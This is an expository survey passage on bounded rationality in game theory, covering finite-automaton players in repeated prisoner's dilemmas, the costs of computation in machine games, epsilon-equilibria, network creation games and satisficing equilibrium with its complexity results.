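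Hardness could explain the long searches. Participants could see the value and weight of their current selection but not whether a better one existed, and proving that none does can take as much work as finding the best. Those who found the best selection often did so quickly, but Murawski and Bossaerts report that they did not seem to realise it.

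## What happens when players are machines of limited size, or pay to compute?

Oprea's subjects wanted more pay for each additional state in a rule they had to follow. Game theorists have measured a strategy's complexity by its number of states since the 1980s, after Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that finite automata could represent players of limited rationality. Some of their models cap the number of states a player can use, and others set no cap but assume that she prefers fewer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cap makes cooperation possible in cases where standard theory rules it out. When players instead prefer fewer states, some of the cooperation that standard theory allows is undermined.

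### Too few states to count the rounds

Suppose that in each round, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both players know that the game has *n* rounds, they defect in every round in any equilibrium. Each defects in the last round because the other has no later chance to punish her. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains her nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

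Tit for tat is an automaton with two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Two tit-for-tat players never leave state 1, and each earns 3*n*. A player who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 3(*n* − 1) + 4 = 3*n* + 1. Her automaton must first defect in round *n*. The opponent always cooperates, so the automaton's input never changes. If it were in the same state in two of the first *n* − 1 rounds, it would cycle through the same cooperating states forever and never defect. It therefore needs *n* states, *n* − 1 for cooperating and one for defecting.

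As in the ten-round game, defecting before the last round doesn't raise a player's score against tit for tat. So if each automaton must have at least two but fewer than *n* states, tit for tat is a best response to itself, as the lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* point out. In a game of 100 rounds, a player with 99 states can earn at most 300 points against tit for tat, and a player with 100 states can earn 301.

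Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that cooperation can survive much higher caps. In his later survey, Neyman states the result for any whole number *k*. If the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both caps lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$, some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/*k* of the cooperative payoff. With *k* = 10, the caps can be as large as $T^{10}$, and each player still earns about 2.9 or more per round.

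With so many states, the players could easily count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to use up those states. The slides describe how Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis did this in 1994. Each player opens with a random "business card", a sequence of *d* moves, and the next *d* rounds even out the scores. The players then cooperate for a long stretch, prove that they remember the cards, cooperate for another stretch, and so on. They prove that they remember by playing a combination of the two cards, for example cooperating where the cards match and defecting where they differ. A player who gets it wrong faces defection for the rest of the game. Ariel Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the opening sequence in Neyman's version "a password to heaven". There are about a million possible 20-move cards, and the automaton needs separate states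 for each of them throughout the cooperative stretch. If the cap allows just enough states for that, none remain for counting the stretches.

This construction also shows how large the cap can be. Filling *s* states takes a card of roughly $\log_2 s$ moves. If the cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game, the cards take up a negligible part of a long game, and average payoffs can get arbitrarily close to 3. If the cap grows exponentially, the cards take up a fixed share of the game or all of it. Neyman proves that above some exponential cap, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no cap. This is easy to see at $2^n - 1$ states, because the automaton then has one state for every situation a strategy must cover. Since *b* bits of memory can distinguish $2^b$ states, the theorem means that cooperation is possible when the players' memory in bits is small compared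 with the number of rounds. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, only one of the two players needs such a limit.

The cap allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two one-state automata that always defect are still in equilibrium, and the theorem covers every average payoff in between. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, consider the cooperative strategies too complicated to explain why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a pattern designed to exhaust the automaton would break down under noise. If one player misreads one of the other's moves, both end up defecting for the rest of the game.

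A player gains surprisingly little from being allowed a larger automaton than the opponent's. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with *m* states can choose *m* moves at random and repeat them forever. Neyman reports a 1993 theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath that the opponent gains almost nothing in the long run from a bigger automaton unless its size grows exponentially with *m*. With somewhat more than $2^m$ states, the opponent can keep guessing the cycle until a guess is right, and then win every round.

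### Threats that nobody carries out

In a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever, players can sustain cooperation without a limit on the size of their machines, because each can threaten to defect forever if the other defects. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether players would keep the states needed to carry out this threat. He assumed that a player cares first about her average payoff per round and, among automata that earn the same average, prefers the one with the fewest states. He interpreted this preference as a tiny fee for maintaining each state, whether or not she uses it.

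Two tit-for-tat players never use state 2, in which they would defect, so either of them can drop it and still earn 3 a round. That player's automaton then always cooperates, and the other player does better by always defecting. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium. The same is true of two players who each cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

A cap on states and a preference for fewer states lead to different results because they eliminate different states. A cap puts no penalty on the states below it, so tit for tat keeps the state that punishes defection, and the cap rules out only the long counter needed to exploit tit for tat. A player with Rubinstein's preferences would build a counter of any length to gain one cent, but she drops any state that doesn't raise her payoff, including the one that punishes defection.

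A threat can survive if the players also use its states when nobody is being punished. Rubinstein gives the example of two players who take turns. A player in the "take" state defects until the other cooperates, then moves to the "give" state. There she cooperates once and returns to "take", whatever the other does. If one player starts by taking and the other by giving, they earn 4 and 0 in turn, for an average of 2. If one of them refuses to give, the other goes on taking, and both earn 1 until she relents. Each player regularly uses both states, so neither can drop one.

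Rubinstein's 1986 solution requires that neither player wants to switch to another automaton at any point in the game, so each automaton must keep returning to all its states. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out steady cooperation and leaves only permanent defection and cycles in which one player defects while the other cooperates.

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, let the players choose their automata once, before the game starts, and cooperation becomes possible again. Both can use this automaton:

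| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-off (start) | Defect | Show-off | Cooperative |
| Cooperative | Cooperate | Cooperative | Show-off |

Both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, for an average of 3. A player who replaced this automaton with one that always cooperates would keep her opponent in the show-off state and earn nothing. If she always defected, she would earn 1 and 4 in turn, an average of 2.5. So she needs both states, but she needs the show-off state only for the first round. If she could discard states during the game, as in the 1986 version, she would drop it after that round, and the cooperation would unravel. Rubinstein defended the 1986 requirement by observing that institutions and human abilities decay when people don't use them regularly.

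Even when players choose their machines only once, a preference for fewer states rules out many outcomes that standard theory allows. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat a cycle of eight rounds. They both cooperate in five rounds, Ann alone defects in two, and both defect in one. Ann averages 3 and Bob 2, both more than the 1 that each could secure by always defecting. But Bob cooperates both when Ann cooperates and when she defects alone. His machine can use the same state for one round of each kind, because Ann's move determines which state comes next. This saves Bob a state without changing the play, so the original pair of machines was not an equilibrium.

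By this reasoning, whenever one player changes her move in the cycle, the other must change his too. So the players either mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which gives them equal average payoffs between 1 and 3, or alternate between the two outcomes where one defects alone, which gives them average payoffs that add up to 4.

In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) show that this restriction depends on two of Rubinstein and Abreu's assumptions, that the number of states matters only for breaking ties and that players cannot choose their automata at random. Hernández and Solan instead subtract a small amount per state from the average payoff and allow random choice. As that amount shrinks towards zero, every pair of average payoffs that is feasible in the game and gives both players more than 1 becomes possible in equilibrium again, including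 3 for Ann and 2 for Bob.

In Hernández and Solan's construction, players save states by using some of them for several purposes, and in those states certain defections go unpunished. An opponent who knew which states these were could exploit them, but each player hides them by choosing an automaton at random. Finding them takes a very large automaton, which costs more than the exploitation would earn. If players cared about the number of states only when payoffs were tied, the opponent would build it anyway. Adding a cost for states without random choice does not change Rubinstein and Abreu's result. Random choice without the cost adds some outcomes, but Hernández and Solan do not know how many.

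The kind of penalty on complexity may also affect which strategies evolve. *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1996) describes simulations in which a population of mostly hostile automata evolved towards cooperation. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised automata for their size, but not when it penalised them for switching states often. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate never switch states, so the second penalty doesn't affect them.

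### Putting a price on strategies

A cap and a preference for fewer states are both special cases of a cost attached to each strategy. A cap sets the cost at zero up to the limit and at infinity above it. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, study games in which each player's payoff falls by the cost of the strategy she chooses. In their main example, two people prepare for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each buys either program A for $10,000 or program B for $50,000. The table shows how often White wins:

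| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | 55% | 13% |
| **White buys B** | 93% | 51% |

Program B costs $40,000 more than program A. Whatever Black buys, B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth only $38,000, so White buys A. B raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000, so Black buys B. White would win more often than Black if both used the same program, but with these purchases Black wins 87 per cent of the time and expects a net gain of $37,000, compared with $3,000 for White.

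Costs of this kind don't make equilibria harder to find in games where they were already easy to find. When two players compete for a fixed prize, we can imagine that each pays her cost to the other instead of losing it. The payoffs then add up to the prize again, and neither player's best response changes, because she can't influence what the other pays her. The equilibria are therefore those of a zero-sum game, which a computer can find in polynomial time. A potential game also remains a potential game when players have these costs, and its new potential is the old one minus everyone's costs. For instance, drivers who dislike complicated routes will still settle into an equilibrium if they change routes one at a time.

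### Paying for each calculation

Ben-Sasson and colleagues attach a fixed cost to a strategy, but a program may take a second on one input and a year on another. Halpern and Pass therefore define a *machine game*, in which each player chooses a program, formally a Turing machine. The program reads the player's private information, may toss coins, and outputs an action. A complexity function gives a number to each program on each input, such as its running time or the memory it uses. Player *i* receives the payoff

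$$u_i(t, a, c),$$

where *t* lists everyone's private information, *a* everyone's actions and *c* everyone's complexities. The programs are in Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her expected payoff by choosing a different one.

Their opening example has one player. She receives a random odd number and can either take $1 or say whether the number is prime, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1,000 if she is wrong. If computing is free, she should work out the answer however long the number is. If computing costs money, she should do so only when it costs less than $1. She should not guess. About 3% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, so answering "not prime" without checking a number of that length loses about $27 on average.

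Testing whether a number is prime takes only polynomial time, so the hardness theorems do not apply to this choice, but a model that reduces a player's payoff for computing still does. Such a model can also explain why someone avoids a calculation in one particular case, which no worst-case theorem can.

Stored answers are still a problem in the machine game. If the player's number happens to be prime, a program that prints "prime" without reading the number wins $2 and computes nothing. Halpern and Pass's definition avoids this by comparing programs on their expected payoff before the player receives her number.

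#### Games without an equilibrium

Nash's theorem can fail when randomising lowers a player's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and suppose that 1 is subtracted from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move earns at least as much as any mixture before the subtraction, and less is subtracted for it, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could win by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

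Rock-paper-scissors still has no exact equilibrium if only steps beyond the first 10,000 reduce a player's payoff. A program that tosses a fair coin at most *T* times can produce only probabilities that are multiples of $1/2^T$, and one third is not among them. A player could get exact thirds by tossing twice and playing rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads. She would have to toss again after two tails, however, so the number of tosses has no fixed limit. The game does have a very close approximate equilibrium, in which each player uses this method but plays rock in the rare case that she is still tossing after 10,000 steps.

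Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players can randomise for free over a finite set of deterministic programs, their private information has finitely many values, and a program can compute the payoffs. Choosing among finitely many programs is an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. They defend free randomisation by arguing that a mixed strategy can describe what the other players believe about someone who in fact uses one definite program, so nobody has to randomise.

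#### Charging for memory

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds *N*, Halpern and Pass subtract a small amount α from a player's payoff if her program uses memory. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and a lone defector gets 5, so a player facing tit for tat gains 2 by defecting in the last round, but she has to keep track of the round number to do it. Points in each round are worth δ times those in the round before, where δ is more than one half, so the gain is worth $2\delta^N$. Tit for tat is a best response to itself if α is at least that large and the game has more than two rounds. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, an α of about 0.01 points is enough.

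The result depends on tit for tat carrying no charge for memory. As a finite automaton, tit for tat needs two states to store the opponent's last move. Halpern and Pass instead give the program that move as a signal in each round, so it uses no memory. If storing one move carried any charge, a player facing tit for tat would switch to always cooperating, which earns the same and needs no storage. Her opponent would then defect in every round, as in Rubinstein's model. Oprea's subjects wanted extra pay even for two-state rules, which suggests that people find even such simple rules somewhat burdensome.

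Halpern and Pass propose testing their explanation by showing players a counter of the rounds that remain. If players then defect more towards the end, remembering the round number was probably a burden. But counting may be less of a burden than the automaton models imply. An automaton needs 100 states to count to 100, while a computer needs only seven bits, and Oprea's subjects asked for less money to follow a four-state rule when they could count instead of tracking the states.

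A more general worry is that a suitable choice of costs can explain any behaviour. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any strategies a program can play form an equilibrium if the costs of every alternative are high enough. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be inferior because switching is a nuisance. This is plausible, but the prediction then depends on the costs, which someone has to measure separately.

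### When the reply needs a bigger machine

In games that never end, a player facing a finite automaton with *m* states always has a best response that is itself an automaton with at most *m* states, so if both players are limited to the same number of states, neither can gain by using more. This fails in a game of *n* rounds, where the best response to tit for tat needs *n* states although tit for tat has only two. It fails more thoroughly when players are general computer programs with limits on time or memory.

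*Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* finds that best responses get harder to compute as the opponent's computing power grows. A player can compute her best response to an opponent whose program runs in polynomial time if she has a device that instantly answers any question in NP. If the opponent has such a device too, the player may need one for a harder class of questions, and so on with no known end. When memory is limited instead, finding a best response is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Playing that response can also take more memory than the opponent's strategy. Under a standard conjecture about computation with limited memory, no fixed multiple of the opponent's memory, plus the small amount needed to count the rounds, is always enough.

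Tightening a limit can therefore create equilibria as well as destroy them. Two players may be in equilibrium only because the reply that would beat one of them takes too long to compute. If two time limits are far enough apart, each permits some equilibria that the other does not. To predict play, a modeller has to know roughly how much time the players have.

There may also be no best response within the limit. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018), two players receive the same list of code-breaking puzzles, and whoever solves more of them wins. Trying every answer to puzzle number *i* takes about $n^i$ steps, where *n* measures the size of the game. Any polynomial-time program has some fixed exponent *r* and almost never solves puzzles beyond number 60*r*, so a rival with a large enough exponent beats it.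 Both players would always want a program with a larger exponent, so no pair of polynomial-time programs is in equilibrium. Halpern, Pass and Reichman compare this to the arms race among Bitcoin miners. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to reverse. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not rule out such functions, provided that computing them takes many more steps than their input has digits.

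Ignoring negligible gains restores equilibrium in some games that use encryption. In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) consider a player who seals a choice between two options in an envelope, and an opponent who guesses which she chose. In another version of the game, she sends an encrypted message instead. The opponent can then always improve his chances a little by spending longer trying to break the encryption, so he has no exact best response. But if negligible gains are ignored, every equilibrium of the envelope game corresponds to an equilibrium of the encrypted game. Ignoring negligible gains does not help in the puzzle game, because a faster program wins outright.

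### Who finds the best machine?

The players in these models still optimise. Each chooses the automaton or program that does best against the others, given a limit on its size or a cost of computing, but the models leave out the cost of finding that best choice. Rubinstein said in 1986 that he was leaving this cost out. Halpern and Pass do the same, and consider their model appropriate when players have enough experience to know how every program behaves on every relevant input.

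Choosing a machine can be much harder than running it. Ben-Porath's player, who faces an automaton drawn at random, may need only a small automaton to play well but cannot find it in polynomial time. Papadimitriou showed in 1992 that capping the number of states can make the choice harder if the cap forces the player to use a smaller automaton than her opponent's. A player with less capacity then has a harder problem to solve before the game begins, which is a strange way to represent limited reasoning.

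Halpern and Pass suggest letting each player start with a few programs that she understands, one of which is thinking. Running it may produce new programs or better estimates of how the existing ones perform, and she stops when she believes she has enough good options. But if working out probabilities and payoffs also reduces her utility, it is unclear what an optimal choice would be before she has worked them out, and she again faces the regress of deciding how to decide.

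The objection is weaker when players choose among only a few strategies. The chess players compare only two programs, whose prices they know and whose strength they could learn from test games. Ben-Sasson and colleagues argue that people in real life do simplify by analysing small sets of strategies. The prediction then depends on which strategies are included. If White could buy a third program as strong as B for $45,000, White would do so, and Black would lose its large advantage.

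## What changes if players accept an action that is good enough?

Simon's house seller takes the first offer above an aspiration level, whereas players who pick the best machine are still optimising. To apply this idea to games, theorists have to define "good enough" for several players at once. They have based definitions on how much a player loses by not playing a best response, whether she could gain from one small change, and how her action ranks among her alternatives.

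### A loss small enough to ignore

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Computer scientists mostly use it as an approximation, but it can also describe people who don't bother with small gains. Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) applies it to an industry where the same firms choose their outputs in each of a fixed number of periods. Perfect optimisers would abandon a cartel in the last period, and therefore in every earlier one. If the firms are content to come close to their best replies, and the industry lasts long enough relative to their number, there are equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the number of periods, every equilibrium is close to perfect competition.

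Players who ignore a gain of less than 1 per cent can cooperate throughout a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. With the original payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 for a lone defector), two players who cooperate until the other defects, and then always defect, earn 300 each. The most either can gain by changing strategy is 2 points, by defecting in round 100.

The size of the loss depends on when the player measures it. In Halpern and Pass's 50-round game with discounting, the 2 points from defecting in the last round are worth only about 0.01 at the start. In round 50 they are worth the full 2, and a player who forgoes them gives up 40 per cent of what she could earn in that round. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore require every action to be within ε of a best response when the player takes it. In the prisoner's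 dilemma this restores the standard result. Cooperating in the last round always earns at least 1 point less than defecting, so if ε is below 1 and nobody randomises, both players defect in the last round and, working backwards, in all the others.

Firms that choose quantities have more leeway, because a small departure from the best output lowers profit very little. If a firm earns 900 by producing its best output of 30 units, and each extra unit lowers the price by 1, it still earns 899 by producing 29. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) showed that in repeated games with smooth payoffs, a very small ε supports full cooperation until very near the end.

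*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) studies a milder threat than defecting for the rest of the game. After a first defection, both players defect for a limited number of rounds and then cooperate again, and only a second defection ends cooperation for good. With the payoffs above and no discounting, one round of punishment is enough, because the defector loses in it the 2 points she gained. The other player has a reason to resume cooperation only if at least two rounds remain after the punishment.

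When a best response is hard to compute, it can also be hard for a player to tell whether her action is within ε of it. The newcomer to a network can add up the cost of her links, but she can't tell how far this is above the minimum without knowing something about the minimum. She can much more easily check whether a small change would help.

### One link at a time

Alon, Demaine and colleagues (2010), in *Basic Network Creation Games*, object to Nash equilibrium in network games because players with limited computing power cannot tell whether they are in one. They propose swap equilibrium instead, in which no player can reduce the sum of her distances to the others by replacing one of her links with a different one. A player can check all her possible swaps in polynomial time, and she doesn't need to know the price of a link, since a swap leaves her with the same number of links.

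This undemanding test can determine the shape of the whole network. Suppose that a network without loops contains four nodes in a row, v–a–b–w, and let each node's group be the node itself plus any others that hang from it. If v moves its link from a to b, it gets one step closer to the groups of b and w and one step further from a's group. So v is content only if a's group is at least as large as those of b and w together. By the same argument, w is content only if b's group is at least as large as those of a and v together. These conditions cannot both hold, so a network in which every node is content has no such row. It must be a star, with one node in the centre and all the others linked to it.

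*Greedy Selfish Network Creation* (Lenzner, 2012) also lets players buy or delete a link. In its greedy equilibrium, no player can lower her cost by buying, deleting or swapping one link of her own, but she may still miss a better strategy that requires several changes at once. For example, in a ring of five nodes with a link price of 3, a player who has bought both of her links pays 6 for them. Her distances to the other nodes are 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, so her total cost is 12. Deleting a link would raise her cost to 13, adding one would raise it to 14, and no swap would bring it below 12. But if she deleted both links and bought one to a node two steps away, her distances would be 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8 and her total cost would be 11.

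Lenzner proved that in a greedy equilibrium, a player's cost is at most three times what it would be with her best response, and that in a network without loops she is already playing a best response. The proof relies on links partly replacing one another, so if no single extra link is worth its price, no set of extra links is either.

If a player instead cares only about her distance to the farthest node, her cost in a greedy equilibrium can be many times her minimum, and the multiple can grow in proportion to the number of players. When two nodes are equally far away in opposite directions, linking to one of them leaves her largest distance unchanged, while linking to both may reduce it. Alon and colleagues built networks in which nobody gains by changing one link, yet the longest distance grows like $\sqrt{n}$ for *n* nodes. When players can change *k* links at once, the longest distance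 in their examples grows like $n^{1/(k+1)}$. With a million nodes, that is roughly 1,000 steps if players consider changing one link and 100 steps if they consider changing two.

### Second best in the 11–20 game

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, define "good enough" by rank. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player's action is among her top *k* replies to what the others do, and *k* can differ between players. If *k* is 1 for everyone, this is a pure Nash equilibrium. In a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium of a two-player game, each player plays her best or second-best reply. A player doesn't need to know the rank of her action, or even all of her options. For example, someone who looks at eight of ten hotels and books the best of those eight gets one of the top three.

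*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game that shows the difference between rank and loss. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The best reply to any request above 11 is to ask for one shekel less, and the best reply to 11 is 20, because nobody can request 10. Two players cannot each ask for one shekel less than the other, and if one asks for 11 and the other for 20, the first would rather ask for 19, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The second-best reply to any request above 11 is 20, the largest sum a player can get without the bonus. The game therefore has three (2,2)-satisficing equilibria, in which both players ask for 20 or either one asks for 20 and the other for 19.

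A player who asks for 20 against 19 makes her second-best reply, but earns 18 shekels less than the 38 she would have earned by asking for 18. A player who asks for 12 against 11 makes her ninth-best reply out of ten, but earns only 8 shekels less than the 20 she could have earned. Therefore, no pure ε-equilibrium exists until ε reaches 8, and pure ε-equilibria contain only low requests as long as ε is below 18.

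Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates who had not studied game theory. The table compares their requests with the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium.

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

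In the mixed equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 must earn 20 on average. Asking for 19 earns that much if the other player asks for 20 one time in 20, asking for 18 does if the other player asks for 19 two times in 20, and so on. Half of all requests would then be 15 or 16, but only 7 per cent of the students asked for these amounts.

The (2,2)-satisficing equilibria consist of high requests, as most of the students' requests were, but they miss the most common ones. If we pair the students at random, only about 2 per cent of pairs are in one of the three equilibria. With *k* = 4 for both players, there are 15 satisficing equilibria among the 100 possible pairs of requests, and they cover a little over half of the students' pairs. The students' reasons also had little to do with accepting a second-best action. Almost all who asked for 17, 18 or 19 said that they were trying to undercut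 the other player by one, after guessing how far the other would undercut them. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found at best a little learning when people played repeatedly.

Satisficing equilibrium can also allow too many outcomes. In the Traveler's Dilemma, as Pradelski and Tarbush present it, two players each request between $2 and $11, and both receive the lower request. If the requests differ, the player who asked for less gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. The only pure equilibrium is for both to request $2, but people in experiments tend to request large amounts. Both players requesting $11 is a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium, which fits the experiments better. But every other pair of equal requests is also a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium, so the theory needs a further assumption to choose among them.

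### Almost every large game has one

Suppose we create a game by ranking each player's actions at random, separately for each combination of actions the others might take. With *n* players and *m* actions each, there are $m^n$ combinations of actions, and in each one the chance that every player's action is a best reply to the others' is $1/m^n$. The average number of pure equilibria is therefore exactly one. Some games have several, and in large games the share with none approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

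Suppose any one player may play her second-best reply while all the others best-respond. Each combination of actions then has *n* more ways to qualify, so the average number of qualifying combinations per game rises from 1 to *n* + 1. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the share of games without such a combination shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. By their bound, at least 99.8 per cent of games with 30 players and three actions each have one. The result depends on letting that player be anyone. If we name her in advance, the average is only 2 and the share of games with a qualifying combination stays near 86 per cent.

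There can be a great many satisficing equilibria when every player may choose either a best or a second-best reply. A random game with 30 players has $2^{30}$ of them on average, or about a billion. If each player has ten actions, these are a tiny fraction of the $10^{30}$ possible combinations, so the theory is precise in that sense, but an economist still has about a billion outcomes to choose from.

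Players can reach a satisficing equilibrium through a simple adjustment process. In each period, every player has some chance of reconsidering her action. If nothing has changed since she last did, she keeps it. Otherwise she picks at random from her top *k* replies to what the others are doing now. In the 11–20 game with *k* = 2, suppose Ann asks for 17 and Bob for 18. When Bob reconsiders, he picks 16 or 20. If he picks 20, Ann picks 19 or 20 when she next reconsiders, and either choice gives a satisficing equilibrium. They may still leave it, but once each has happened to choose the same request again, with no change in between, they both stay.

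Pradelski and Tarbush prove that this process converges with certainty in nearly all games with many players, provided every *k* is at least 2 and the number of actions per player is bounded. In most games, some sequence of moves leads from any starting point to a satisficing equilibrium, and players who choose at random will eventually follow such a sequence. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

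Random games are a poor model of an industry because firms' interests are related. Pradelski and Tarbush also consider firms that choose production processes and prefer those whose inputs few others use. If all firms rank the processes the same way, the game is a potential game and has a pure equilibrium. If each firm also likes to share a process with one particular competitor when inputs are equally crowded, a pure equilibrium may not exist, but there is always a combination of processes in which every firm plays its best or second-best reply.

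Other games have no satisficing equilibrium even if *k* is large. Let Ann, Bob and Carol each choose 0, 1 or 2. Each player's payoff is the remainder when the sum of the three numbers, plus 1 for Ann, 2 for Bob or 3 for Carol, is divided by 3. Whatever they choose, one player gets 0, one gets 1 and one gets 2. The player who gets 0 would get 1 or 2 by switching to either other action, so somebody is always playing their worst reply. A game can have this property only if some player has no more actions than there are players. If every player has more, each player's worst replies make up so small a share of the combinations of actions that in at least one combination nobody is playing their worst reply.

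### Avoiding only the worst reply

A satisficing theory must at least require a combination of actions in which nobody plays her worst reply. Even deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, which Ahunbay and colleagues prove using the game of Ann, Bob and Carol. For the list of conditions on 100 true-or-false variables, each variable gets its own trio of players, who choose 0, 1 or 2 and receive the remainders as before. All 300 players also get a bonus of 4 if the members of each trio agree on 0 (false) or 1 (true) and the resulting settings meet every condition.

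If some setting meets all the conditions, the players can adopt it. Anyone who then switches breaks her trio's agreement and loses the bonus, so everyone is playing a best response. If no setting works, nobody gets the bonus, and in each trio the player with a remainder of 0 is playing her worst reply. So the players can all avoid their worst replies only if the conditions have a solution. The same construction works for any fixed number of actions, so even with 1,000 actions each, it is as hard for all the players to avoid their worst replies as to find their best ones.

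In a potential game, there is always a combination of actions in which every player avoids her worst reply, because a pure equilibrium always exists, but finding one such combination is PLS-complete. The proof starts from potential games with two actions per player, in which finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. Ahunbay and colleagues replace each player with a committee whose members all receive her payoff and whose choices together determine her action. Under their voting rule, there is always some member who would reverse the committee's decision by making any other choice. If the original player could gain by switching, this member is playing her worst reply. So if every member avoids her worst reply, no original player could gain by switching, and the committees' decisions form a pure equilibrium of the original game. With two choices per member, the rule can be whether an odd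 number of members choose 1. With three choices, the construction uses committees of 144, and the proof that a suitable rule exists assigns decisions to the possible votes at random.

Finding a suitable combination of actions becomes easier if some players may do badly. Suppose a fraction α of the players must each play an action in their top fraction β. When α is at most β, random choice is enough, because each player who picks at random has a chance of at least β of picking a good action, so on average at least a fraction β of the players do. A computer that draws and checks one more random combination than there are players finds a suitable one at least half the time. When α is greater than β, the problem is NP-hard. If everyone has ten actions, it is easy to find a combination in which 90 per cent of the players avoid their worst reply, but hard to guarantee a higher percentage. For best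 responses, the limit is 10 per cent.

Ahunbay and colleagues also found a class of games in which it is NP-complete to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, but easy to find actions that let every player avoid her worst reply. In these games each player has many actions, and her payoff depends only on her own action and those of a few neighbours. If each player has at most three neighbours, 28 actions are enough. A player who chooses at random then picks her worst reply at most one time in 28. Whether she does so is linked to whether her neighbours and their neighbours do, at most nine other players in all. Because worst replies are this rare and this loosely linked, the Lovász Local Lemma guarantees that some combination of actions avoids them all. A computer can find one by repeatedly drawing new actions for a player with a worst reply and her neighbours.

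### Why most games can be easy and some hard

Nearly all large games have a satisficing equilibrium close to a Nash equilibrium, but deciding whether the players in a game can all avoid even their worst replies is NP-complete. These results are compatible because they cover different collections of games. In a random game, each combination of actions has an independent chance of being a satisficing equilibrium, and there are so many combinations that some almost certainly are. In the game built from the list of conditions, the payoffs all depend on whether the list has a solution, so the combinations can all fail together.

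Almost no random game has a short description, either. Thirty players with two actions each can rank their replies in roughly $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ ways, while a rule of 10,000 binary digits can specify at most $2^{10{,}000}$ different games. Games with short rules are therefore such a small share of the total that a theorem could hold for all but a vanishing fraction of games and still be false for every one with a short rule. The games economists write down nearly always have short rules, and they are neither random nor built to be difficult. Ahunbay and colleagues leave open how hard typical games are under a more realistic distribution.

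An equilibrium that exists may also be hard to find. In a random game with 30 players and three actions each, a computer that drew combinations of actions at random would need about 190,000 attempts on average to find one in which nobody plays her worst reply. With 100 players it would need about $4 \times 10^{17}$. Random adjustment cannot always be fast either, for the reason Jain gave about markets. If it quickly reached a satisficing equilibrium in every potential game, simulating it would be a fast randomised method for every problem in PLS.

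Finding a highly ranked action can be hard for a single player too, even if it need not be the best. Suppose the newcomer will accept her second-best set of links. We can add a variable that appears in none of the conditions, which adds three nodes to the network, all linked to each other. She can cover them by linking to any of the three, so if the conditions have a solution, at least three sets of links share the lowest cost. Any higher-cost set then has at least three better alternatives and cannot be second best. Finding one of her top two sets is therefore NP-hard, and with more such variables, so is finding one of her top hundred.

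Considering one link at a time makes a player's own problem easy, but it doesn't make the group's problem easy in general. When each player has only two actions, the only small change she can make is to switch to the other action, so if she gains nothing by switching, she is already playing a best response. Such players can therefore take exponentially long to adjust, just as drivers choosing routes can.

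## What if players reason only a few steps?

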